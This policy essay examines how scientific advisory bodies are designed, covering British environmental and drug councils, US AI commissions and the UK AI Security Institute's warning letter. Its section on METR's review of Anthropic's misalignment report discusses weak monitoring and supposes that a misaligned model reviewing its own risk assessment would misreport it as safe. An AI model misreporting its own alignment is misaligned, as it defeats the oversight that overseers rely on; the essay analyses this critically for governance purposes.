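Andy Stirling, a British science policy researcher, argued in *Keep it complex* (2010) that pressure for a single definitive answer pushes advisers to treat deep uncertainty as if it were a measurable risk. He collected 63 peer-reviewed studies of the risks of different energy technologies. Single studies often gave narrow ranges, but together they supported no clear ranking of the technologies. A minister who commissioned just one study could have received almost any ranking, stated with apparent confidence. Stirling wanted advice to be "plural and conditional", setting out several reasonable answers and the assumptions behind each.

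The usual reply is that divided advice is easier to ignore. A minister who receives three answers can pick the convenient one and truthfully claim expert support. In the British survey of committee members, scientists who saw more uncertainty were less likely to report that government always followed their advice, which is consistent with this worry. Reporting a consensus is also valuable when the experts do agree, because a company that wants to release a dangerous model will look hard for a dissenter.

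But if a committee has to sign one text, its members will tend to weaken the wording until everybody can accept it, and a regulator can't act on "some risks remain". Ministers can ignore that wording as easily as they can ignore a split committee. It seems better to ask members to agree on what the evidence is and let them disagree on what it implies, with a limit of perhaps three answers. Each answer should come with the assumption it depends on and the number of members who support it. If the regulator must then name the assumption it has adopted, others can see whether it picked the convenient answer. Members who disagree only because they want different things should say so.

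### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic gave METR the narrow task of reviewing the part on misalignment, which made a definite claim for METR to examine: that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July.

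For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed.

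So they separated two questions that a requester can easily confuse: whether the conclusion is true, and whether the evidence offered establishes it. A regulator should ask for both answers every time. If the conclusion is true but the evidence doesn't establish it, the decision may be fine today, but the method behind it could fail next time. Here, if the risk was low because the models could not do much harm, the finding also lapses when a more capable model arrives, regardless of the date on the report.

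The review did not cover the other two dangers. A government that learns one company's risk is low still does not know whether it is low enough, or what the company's rivals are doing. The misalignment section also lists considerations that Anthropic had placed outside its scope. Anthropic set the scope, although a reviewer can point out such gaps.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a veto could distort the public record even if every published review were unaltered, because readers wouldn't see the vetoed ones.

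METR had far more access for its next commission, on automated research. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider with less access might not have been able to support the second finding.

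According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. This left readers less able to check the assessment. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that redactions had occurred and state whether its findings depended on them. It also listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. A regulator should insist on at least these terms, and could send a second reviewer to see the redacted material, since the public can't.

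### AI systems as respondents

A requester can now also put some questions to AI systems. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots, which it selects on separate questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported in December that the professionals had won by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 20 a year earlier. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, while a 0.26-point gap means about a quarter of one per cent less.

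Either team could be somewhat better, although people have called this result a tie. The p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. Metaculus warned of the same uncertainty in its spring comparison, in which the professionals led by 1.25 points over 99 questions. In the summer, individual professionals still took the top four places. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July on a different set of questions.

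Typical Metaculus questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date. When a question has a date and an outcome nobody can dispute, a regulator has little reason to wait for a human panel. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that a team of top forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. A regulator could ask the bots tonight whether a rival will release a comparable model within three months. In the earlier commission, the panel had to answer once assuming the rival would and once assuming it wouldn't.

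The regulator should pick a few bots with good records. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest lost to the professionals by about 12 points because the weak bots lowered the average. Even good bots may share underlying models and news sources, in which case ten of them provide much less information than ten independent respondents would.

Bots can also be rerun on past events in a way that panels can't. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how their owners can give them only the data available before an event and repeat the forecast with different instructions. A regulator could test a draft question in the same way. If small changes in wording change the answers a lot, the question is probably ambiguous, and it is better to learn this from a bot beforehand than from an expert four weeks into the work.

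Conditional questions, such as what would happen if a regulator required staged release, matter most for policy, but the results are much less informative about them. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the experts expected gradual improvement. Today's systems may be much better, but nobody has yet shown that they match the best humans on these questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, adds that AI agents, like people, are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability.

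For now, it makes sense to collect AI forecasts separately and show them beside the human ones. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does this for political events, presenting forecasts and reasoning from three AI companies next to the medians from an expert survey. Human respondents should see the AI answers only after making their first private estimate. Otherwise, the panel may just repeat the AI forecasts at greater expense.

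An AI model's forecasting record, however good, should count for little when the question is whether that model is misaligned. Anthropic's risk report includes a review of its misalignment assessment by Claude, the company's own model. Claude may well find mistakes in the argument, and people can check each one. But its overall verdict is not independent evidence that the risk is low, because a misaligned model would have a reason to give the same answer.

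## Giving a standing body the right to choose its own questions

A commissioned body can answer well and still miss a danger its requester never asked about. The usual remedy is *own-initiative power*, the formal right to take up a matter without being asked. Governments sometimes give this power to a commission that proposes an agenda and then disbands. A permanent body is more useful because it can also return to a subject that ministers have ignored, but this gives them more reasons to abolish it.

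### The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution

For 41 years, Britain had a standing body that could choose its own questions, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. Harold Wilson's government created it, and it first met early in 1970. Its royal warrant told it to advise on pollution at home and abroad, on whether there was enough research, and on "the future possibilities of danger to the environment". The last phrase let members look into harms that no minister had noticed yet. They published 33 reports, about one every 15 months, before the Commission closed in 2011.

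*The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution*, by Lawton, Owens and Eddy, describes how the Commission worked in 2006, when John Lawton chaired it, Susan Owens was a member and Tom Eddy ran the secretariat. Members normally chose their own topics. Ministers had directed the choice only three times, most recently to request a study of people exposed to crop spraying near their homes. The 14 part-time members usually served for about six years, and they interpreted "pollution" to include almost anything that damaged health or the environment. Their reports went to the Queen and then to Parliament, so a department that disliked a report could not withhold it.

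Owens later wrote the standard history of the Commission. At a seminar on her book, reported by O'Hare, she attributed its effectiveness to the combination of a scientific body's authority and members from many disciplines who argued each subject through together. Lawton and his co-authors also thought this diversity helped members frame familiar problems in new ways. A panel of chemists asked about lead in petrol might have considered only how much lead reaches a child's blood, and not what refineries could do about it.

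### How long the influence took

Some reports changed policy almost at once, and others took many years.

| Year | What the Commission proposed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Control a factory's pollution of air, water and land together | The government replied in 1982, and Parliament legislated in 1990 |
| 1983 | Take the lead out of petrol | Ministers agreed the same day, and general sale of leaded petrol ended at the start of 2000 |
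| 1989 | License every release of a genetically engineered organism | Parliament legislated in 1990 |
| 1994 | Stop building roads to keep up with forecast traffic | The government never formally responded |
| 2000 | Cut carbon dioxide emissions by 60% by 2050 | The government adopted the goal in 2003 |

The quick successes came when the government already had a decision to make. In April 1983 ministers faced a strong public campaign against leaded petrol and an election two months away. In 1989 officials were preparing an environment bill that could include the new licences. The 1976 proposal required rival inspectorates to merge their work, and no minister urgently needed that. By 2006 governments had left only two reports unanswered, the one on transport and a 2002 report on aviation. Lawton and colleagues linked the lack of response to a change in environmental politics, from regulating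 factories to asking people to live differently.

The American sociologist Carol Weiss argued in 1977 that social research often works by gradually changing how people see a problem, and less often by informing a particular decision. Pichler, König and Wagner (2026), in *Governing with Evidence*, a collection on advisory councils in several countries, point out that such influence is difficult to evaluate because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Without the Commission, somebody else might have proposed joint pollution control by 1990. The table also relies mostly on reports that the Commission's own people remembered as landmarks, so it probably overstates the Commission's influence.

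The 60% target is the best-known result, and it was conditional advice. Members assumed that the world should keep carbon dioxide in the air below 550 parts per million, about twice the pre-industrial level, and that by 2050 every country should have the same emissions allowance per person. Given both assumptions, Britain had to cut its emissions by about 60% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. The first assumption is partly a judgement about how much danger to accept, and the second is a judgement about fairness. Ministers adopted the 60% as a goal, and in public debate people mostly repeated the number without the assumptions. By 2008 many scientists thought 550 parts per million was too high, and Parliament wrote a cut of 80% by 2050 into law.

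Sir Richard Southwood chaired the Commission when it reported on lead, five years before he chaired the working party on BSE. On lead, the Commission recommended a step that ministers had been resisting. On BSE, the working party did not recommend a wider ban on cattle brains because it thought the proposal would not be adopted. One man's record doesn't prove much, and the working party was new, small and short of evidence. But a body can more easily give ministers unwelcome advice when it has its own warrant and has given such advice for years.

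### Why the government closed it

The coalition government announced in July 2010 that it would abolish the Commission. *The enigma of expertise* (Fisher, 2016), a review of Owens's book, places the closure in the "Bonfire of the Quangos", a mass abolition of public bodies at arm's length from ministers. Ministers wanted to save money, and they also argued that environmental expertise had been scarce in 1970 but was now plentiful.

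They were partly right, because the statutory Climate Change Committee had covered one of the Commission's main subjects since 2008. But having plenty of experts does not replace the right to choose a topic, and most of the other advisers answered questions that officials gave them.

The Commission was easy to close. It existed by royal warrant rather than statute, so ministers did not need a vote in Parliament. Its money came from the environment department, whose policies it often criticised. By the time its slowest recommendations took effect, they had become ordinary policy and were credited to other people. If a report's benefits take 14 years to appear, the body that wrote it has little to show a minister who needs savings this year.

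### Two committees on genetically modified crops

In its 1989 report, the Commission recommended that experts vet each release of a genetically engineered organism. This led to a new commissioned body, the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE), which the Environmental Protection Act 1990 required the government to appoint. ACRE mostly takes one application at a time and advises whether releasing the organism in the proposed way would harm people or the environment.

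By the late 1990s the public was also arguing about whether Britain needed genetically modified (GM) crops, who would control the seeds, and whether organic farms could keep GM pollen out. In 2000 the government set up the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission to give strategic advice on such matters. Its members included people from the seed industry and from groups that campaigned against GM crops.

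The two bodies dealt with the same field trials in different ways. From 1999, researchers sowed half of each trial field with a GM crop that tolerated a particular weedkiller and the other half with a conventional variety, and counted the weeds and insects. In *Crops on Trial* (2001), the biotechnology commission pointed out that the trials measured only how each way of controlling weeds affected farmland wildlife. Many people expected the results to settle whether farmers should grow the crops. The commission called for a public debate before that decision, and the government paid for one in summer 2003.

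About 37,000 people returned questionnaires, and most were wary of or hostile to GM crops. They had chosen to take part, so their answers did not measure national opinion. The organisers also closed the debate before the trial results came out in October, so people had to argue without the best new evidence.

ACRE reviewed the results in January 2004. It advised that growing the beet and spring oilseed rape as they were grown in the trials would harm wildlife, but that growing the maize that way would not. In March ministers approved the maize with conditions, and the company that owned it withdrew it within weeks. ACRE's advice was usable because the question was narrow, and the other commission's work made it harder to present that advice as the answer to every other question.

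The government wound up the biotechnology commission in 2005, while ACRE carried on. The law requires ministers to have a committee like ACRE, and they need its advice to process applications. The biotechnology commission gave them extra work without helping them approve applications. This suggests that a body with the power to choose its own questions should also have some routine task that ministers can't easily do without.

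### What a statute protects

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 created the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs and requires ministers to consult it before they change a drug's legal class. The Act also lets the council give advice whenever it thinks fit, without waiting for ministers to ask.

In 2009 its chair was the psychopharmacologist David Nutt. The council had recently recommended a lower class for ecstasy and opposed a higher one for cannabis, and ministers had rejected its advice both times. In a lecture that July, published in October, Nutt criticised the cannabis decision and cited a ranking of 20 drugs by harm, with alcohol fifth, tobacco ninth, cannabis 11th and ecstasy 18th. The Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him on 30 October, arguing that nobody could be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Five other members resigned within a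 fortnight.

If an adviser can lose the post for repeating in public what the council has already told ministers, other members will be more careful about what they say. Johnson did have a case for removing Nutt. Hans Bethe, who defended the right of scientists to speak unasked, also thought they should abide by the government's decision afterwards. Nutt's ranking was also partly a value judgment, since it depended on how much weight to give addiction, bodily damage and harm to other people. But abiding by a decision doesn't require silence about it, and Nutt was speaking as an academic in his own field.

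The council survived because only Parliament can abolish it and ministers still needed its advice. Ministers appoint its members and can remove them, so Nutt did not have the same protection. In March 2010 the government published principles that protect advisers' academic freedom. Under these principles, ministers should explain publicly why they have rejected scientific advice, but there is no deadline for doing so. In 2011 Parliament dropped the requirement that the council include particular professions, which gave ministers more freedom over appointments.

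The US Congress also established its Office of Technology Assessment by statute, in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office. Committee chairs requested most of its studies, although the board and the director could also start one, so the office mainly answered other people's questions and had limited power to choose its own. Its staff wrote about 750 reports and normally set out options without recommending one.

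In 1995 a new Republican majority, which had promised to cut Congress's own spending, ended the office's funding of about $22 million a year. Critics had also complained that its studies took too long to be useful for legislation. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so the office still exists in law, without staff or funding. The balanced board kept either party from controlling the office, but it could not stop a majority from closing the office by cutting its funding.

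### The AI Security Institute's letter

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models and studies their risks. Ministers have changed its remit by announcement. When it launched in November 2023, the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control over AI. In February 2025 the Technology Secretary renamed the institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the department's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

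The AI Security Institute had mostly avoided telling ministers what to do. DIGIT, a technology news site, carried a description of the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* as "not intended to make policy recommendations". Then on 29 November 2026 the institute's directors sent the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The institute posted it the next day.

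They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were most concerned about AI systems that build better AI systems.

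Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported that Claude models did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It also reported that the average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year, and that Anthropic had not yet recorded a fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

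The directors argued that partial automation is dangerous too. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and any errors those miss can affect the next generation of models. The directors thought the technology could speed up considerably in 2027, but they did not know when or by how much, and noted that shortages of computing power or training data could slow it down. Many of their figures came from the developers' own internal estimates.

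It is unclear whether anyone asked for this letter. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* confirms that Burnham asked the institute to publish it, but not who first proposed writing it. He had talked to the institute in the days before, and the directors dated the letter on a Sunday, the day before he gave evidence to a committee of MPs. So the letter was probably part of a prepared announcement, though the directors may well have pushed for it. Either way, they raised a broad question about the course of AI development, which goes well beyond reporting a test result.

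Burnham quoted their conclusion to the MPs and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. The compact would cover human control, openness about risks, checks by independent experts and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. The institute is to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

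All this happened within a day of the letter's date, so the letter is very unlikely to have been the only cause. Other possible causes are the institute's earlier briefings, Burnham's calls to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a cyberattack that had just taken some of the work and pensions ministry's services offline. Agreement abroad will be harder to reach. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

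Stimson may never have read James Franck's paper in 1945, but the Prime Minister read de Zoete and Burnikell's conclusion aloud to MPs. De Zoete and Burnikell got this hearing partly because they worked inside government. But the warning they have published so far is one the Prime Minister wanted people to hear, and an unwelcome one might never have been published.

### The model the institute could not test

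Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only on 1 September, three months before the letter. The institute would normally have tested the model before release but did not get access, although similar American organisations did. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

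Anthropic gave no reason. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the same report, some British officials suspected at the time that the American government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but nobody had confirmed this. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. By 25 September, Kelly (2026) was reporting in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute might not get new models from either company.

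The institute's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, but its access still depends on the companies' cooperation. Parliament could require access to any model that a company sells in Britain, but that would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which went only to vetted American organisations at launch, or models that companies keep for their own use. The directors warned in their letter that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. These models are also the most likely to be doing AI research. To learn about them, the institute will probably need an agreement with the American government, or company staff who are willing to talk.

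### Writing the founding document

Each of these bodies lacked at least one protection that a founding document could have tried to supply.

| Design choice | What to write | The case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute that names the body and its right to choose topics | Ministers closed the Royal Commission without a vote |
| Topic selection | Members decide, and ministers may fill at most a quarter of the programme | Ministers directed the Royal Commission's choice only three times by 2006 |
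| Budget | A fixed sum for five years | Congress closed its technology office by cutting off the money |
| Secretariat | The body hires and directs its own staff | Norwegian ministry staff rewrote commissions' drafts |
| Right to publish | The body sets the date, and members may speak for themselves | Johnson dismissed Nutt after a lecture |
| Duty to respond | A public reply by a deadline | The 1994 transport report got no reply |
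| Access to information | A legal right to models and records, and protection for staff who come forward | The institute could not test Mythos 5.1 |

The quarter is a guess, but ministers' requests need some limit, because without one members may never have time to use their right to choose topics.

A statute takes time to pass, so a government in a hurry could start with a published letter and promise a bill within two years. The statute should also protect individual members by listing the grounds for dismissal and requiring ministers to publish their reasons for dismissing anyone. Whatever the statute says, a government with a majority can later repeal it or cut the body's budget, but it will have to do so openly.

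Members need a procedure for choosing topics, or they will tend to pick the ones they already work on. Once a year, they could invite suggestions from the public, company staff and government. For each suggestion, they could check whether anybody else is examining it, whether a decision in the next two years might depend on it, and whether they can get the facts. They should publish the shortlist with their reasons. A frontier AI body also can't take 15 months over every question, so it needs a shorter report format for urgent matters, like the alerts that EU law allows the EU's AI scientific panel to send.

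Pichler and colleagues conclude that neither maximum autonomy nor closeness to politics guarantees that advice has an effect. The Royal Commission could say what it liked and sometimes waited years for a reply, while the institute's directors can reach the Prime Minister but work in a minister's department. A designer could give an advisory body regular meetings with ministers, as insiders have, without letting ministers control its publications, staffing or dismissals.

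### The duty to respond

A *duty to respond* requires the decision-maker to answer advice publicly by a deadline. The government still makes the decision, but it cannot reject advice by saying nothing.

The Royal Commission relied on custom for replies to its reports. Governments normally published a detailed reply within a year and informed Parliament. They left only two of its 28 reports unanswered, but both concerned how people travel, where ministers had most to lose by answering. The Climate Change Act 2008 sets a legal deadline instead. The Climate Change Committee reports on progress by the end of June each year, and the government must reply by 15 October.

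A year is too long to wait for a reply on frontier AI. Suppose the institute had warned about automated research in February 2026, when Claude did most of the work in less than 1% of Anthropic's research tasks. A reply 12 months later would have arrived half a year after that share reached 26%. Deadlines of 30 days for replying to an urgent warning and 90 days for replying to a full report seem more reasonable.

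In their reply, ministers should accept, reject or postpone each recommendation and name the person responsible for the next step. If they reject one, they should say whether they dispute the evidence or want a different outcome. If they miss the deadline, the responsible minister should have to appear before a parliamentary committee within two weeks. If a full reply would reveal secrets, the committee could see part of it in private.

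Officials who must reply to a standing body's reports can do so with empty phrases, as when the British government passed findings from the Covid inquiry to policy teams "for consideration". The body has some defence against this, because it can publish its opinion of the reply and return to the subject. It could also abuse the duty to reply by sending a department too many reports, so the statute might limit it to four reports a year that require an answer and let it publish as many others as it likes.

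Burnham answered the institute's letter quickly, but he did not have to answer it point by point. In its statement, 10 Downing Street listed a committee, an international agreement and new standards. Under a duty to respond, the government would also have had to explain what it would do if much more capable systems arrived before there was reliable evidence that anyone could control them.

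## Appointing a temporary commission to propose an agenda

A government can also appoint a temporary commission, which studies a subject, proposes an agenda and then dissolves. The time limit makes it easier to recruit people with demanding jobs. The 15 members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle, and Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business. Members have no future budget to protect, so they are freer to propose merging or closing government offices. Ministers may also accept a temporary commission even if they would never create another body like the Royal Commission, which was able to criticise governments for 41 years.

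The disadvantage of a temporary commission is that, once it closes, nobody remains to explain what a recommendation meant, dispute an empty reply or change the advice when the facts change. The NSCAI closed on 1 October 2021, 14 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its 756-page final report has not been updated.

### Three AI commissions

NSCAI's *The Final Report* quotes the commission's mandate, which was to recommend ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defence. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), Congress also told the commission to consider ethics and the risks of military AI under international law. But a body whose job is to advance a technology is badly placed to ask whether anyone should slow it down. As in Norway, whoever wrote the mandate had done much to frame the commission's questions. The privacy group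 EPIC later criticised the final report for not endorsing a ban on autonomous weapons.

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI to recommend how countries should govern the technology together. According to Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, the body spent nearly a year mapping the gaps in international discussions.

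On 29 September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut their models down. He asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, to lead a working group on what the state should do instead.

| | NSCAI | UN advisory body | California working group |
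|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Advance AI for security and defence | Propose international governance of AI | Propose guardrails for frontier models |
| Members | 15, appointed by the administration and committee leaders in Congress | 39, appointed by the Secretary-General | Three leaders, with academic co-writers |
| Duration | August 2018 to October 2021 | October 2023 to September 2024 | September 2024 to June 2025 |
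| Main recommendations | Research money, recruitment and Pentagon reorganisation | Seven, including a scientific panel and a policy dialogue | Disclosure, outside assessment, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
| What followed | More than 19 recommendations in the next defence act, by its own count | The panel and the dialogue, created in August 2025 | SB 53, signed in September 2025 |

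The three worked at very different speeds. The NSCAI issued an interim report 15 months after its founding act and its first concrete recommendations after 19 months. The California group published a full draft in under six months, and Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The group was small, didn't need an act to create it, and worked at the request of the governor who would sign or veto the next bill.

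### Influence or coincidence

The last row of the table shows only that the laws and institutions came after the advice. To find out whether the advice mattered, an evaluator should check whether a bill, budget or official plan already had the same content before the commission published, and what changed afterwards.

Some of the NSCAI's advice does badly on this test. In its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), it urged the government to double spending on non-defence AI research to $2 billion in the next fiscal year. As the NSCAI pointed out, the President's budget had proposed doubling it by 2022 a month earlier, so its advice could at most have sped up the increase. The same document proposed a national computing resource for AI researchers, but people at Stanford were already campaigning for something similar. When the final report came out, Defense One (2021) noted that many of its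 recommendations matched the new Biden administration's priorities on supply chains, talent and competition with China.

The evidence of influence is better for a more obscure proposal. In March 2020 the NSCAI recommended that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report directly to the Secretary of Defense. The next defence act made that change, according to the news site MeriTalk. Two of the legislators behind the commission, James Langevin and Elise Stefanik, ran the House subcommittee that covered the subject, and Stefanik described working to put many of its recommendations into the act. Sponsors like to claim success, but here there is a specific proposal and a route by which it became law. (The influence didn't last long. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the centre into a new office.)

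Minkara calls the UN's scientific panel on AI "the direct product" of the advisory body's recommendation, which is probably too strong. France and Canada had proposed an AI counterpart to the UN's climate panel in 2018. The Global Digital Compact, the agreement in which governments promised to set up the AI panel, already included one in its first draft in April 2024, five months before the body's final report. However, the body's interim report had called for regular scientific assessments in December 2023, early enough to influence that draft. If the body did persuade governments to create the panel, it was probably through the interim report.

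California's record is mixed. Whistleblower protections were in SB 1047 and in the first full text of SB 53, which came before the working group published anything, so the group can't be credited with them. Requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents were also in SB 1047, but not in that first text. Senator Scott Wiener added them in July 2025, weeks after the group's final report, and cited the report. The group apparently helped revive ideas that the veto of SB 1047 had set back. It also recommended outside assessment of developers' claims, but legislators removed mandatory audits from SB 53 before it passed.

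A commission's overall score should also be compared with a baseline. The think tank FDD (2020) estimates that commissions that did not follow a disaster usually have about 31% of their recommendations adopted in full. It compares this with the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the same 2018 act as the NSCAI, and which got 25 of its 52 legislative recommendations (48%) into one defence act. However, one of the Solarium commissioners worked at FDD, and proposals written as bills may be easier to enact than other recommendations. The defence act also contained 50 other cyber provisions that came from Congress's own committees, members and staff. Congress clearly wanted to legislate on the subject that year, so some of the 25 might have passed without the commission.

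The rules for counting a recommendation as a success matter at least as much. The *Future of Defense Taskforce Implementation Report* (Office of Rep. Moulton, 2023) found that, of 55 recommendations from a congressional task force, 14 were fully or nearly fully implemented, 34 were partly implemented or started, and 7 had stalled. The success rate is 25% if only the first group counts and 87% if the second does too.

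Congress partly remedied this in the defence act for 2022, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*. Each year for two years, the Secretary of Defense had to say whether the Pentagon would carry out each NSCAI recommendation addressed to it, with a timeline if so and reasons if not. The Secretary also had to identify, with a justification, anything the Pentagon was "already implementing through a separate line of effort". An evaluator needs that information to separate the commission's influence from coincidence. But the act passed in December 2021, almost three months after the NSCAI closed, so the commission could not challenge the answers.

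### The American debate in autumn 2026

In October, Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US Commerce Secretary, proposed a new bipartisan commission that would make its first report in six months. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, argued that Congress was unprepared to write AI law and needed somewhere for people with different views to think the problem through. The members would include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, companies, public-interest groups and independent experts. Congress would ask them four questions:

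- What should the federal government do, and what abilities does it urgently need to build?
- What should developers and users of AI be responsible for, and how should the government enforce it?
- How should companies, agencies and allies share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Baird relied on two precedents. After the Cold War, the Aspin–Brown commission reconsidered what American intelligence agencies were for and pointed them towards threats such as terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, the 9/11 Commission proposed reforms that became law. Baird argued that in both cases government institutions had been designed for conditions that no longer existed.

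The Aspin–Brown and 9/11 commissions support the case for rethinking government better than they support the timetable. Congress created Aspin–Brown in 1994, five years after the Berlin Wall fell, and received its report in 1996, but did not fundamentally reorganise the intelligence agencies until after the 2001 attacks. The 9/11 Commission took 20 months. The fast work in Baird's account was done by a private task force at the Markle Foundation, which Baird then ran. The task force produced a plan for sharing intelligence in its first six months. California's working group would be a better precedent for speed, although it advised one state on a fairly narrow subject. The deaths of nearly 3,000 people also added to the pressure to adopt the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, which is why FDD leaves such commissions out of its 31% figure.

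The Center for American Progress, where Baird is a senior fellow, has backed a committee of legislators from both chambers. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* presents this as the most promising route to action on automated AI research, which it describes as a threat too urgent for Congress to ignore. This focus is narrower than that of Baird's four questions, which don't directly address how far companies should let AI systems build their successors.

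Supporters in Congress mostly point to how Congress divides its work among committees. Senator Ben Ray Luján asked for a Senate select committee in September because AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane", as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Luján thought task forces and working groups had taught legislators about AI but could not replace a lasting institution that conducts oversight and produces bills. For example, the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June, would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. None had reached the House floor by mid-September.

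The leaders of those committees are less enthusiastic. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, an Associated Press report. Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics first. In the House, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Party affiliation explains little of this resistance, since Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, described the same pushback to Axios (2025) when he was seeking a select committee early last year.

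House Democrats had a similar fight over climate change before they took control in 2019. They created a select committee, but it could neither write legislation nor issue subpoenas itself. An AI committee with the same limits would in effect be a commission of legislators, with less expertise than Baird's.

National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) predicts that the House will decide on its select committees in the rules it adopts in January. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had not ruled out a select committee as of October. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who supports a joint committee. Schumer has not taken a public position.

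One practical advantage of a select committee is that the two chambers can create it without the President, whereas a commission like the NSCAI normally requires a law. President Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, and the Democrats' 56 Senate seats will be well short of the 67 needed to override a veto. The easiest way round this would be to include the commission in the annual defence act, which *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) calls one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year. If the commission is left out of this year's act, it may have to wait until the end of 2027 for the next one.

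### Does a commission postpone action?

Critics of both proposals can point to what happened to earlier efforts. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate working group formed by Schumer released a report recommending at least $32 billion in spending over three years, and a House task force published a plan that December. Speaker Mike Johnson then declined to reconvene the task force, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*. According to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, such efforts never advanced bills beyond "basic proposals and road maps". Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike* reported that a bipartisan group of House members urged Congress to take up legislation immediately.

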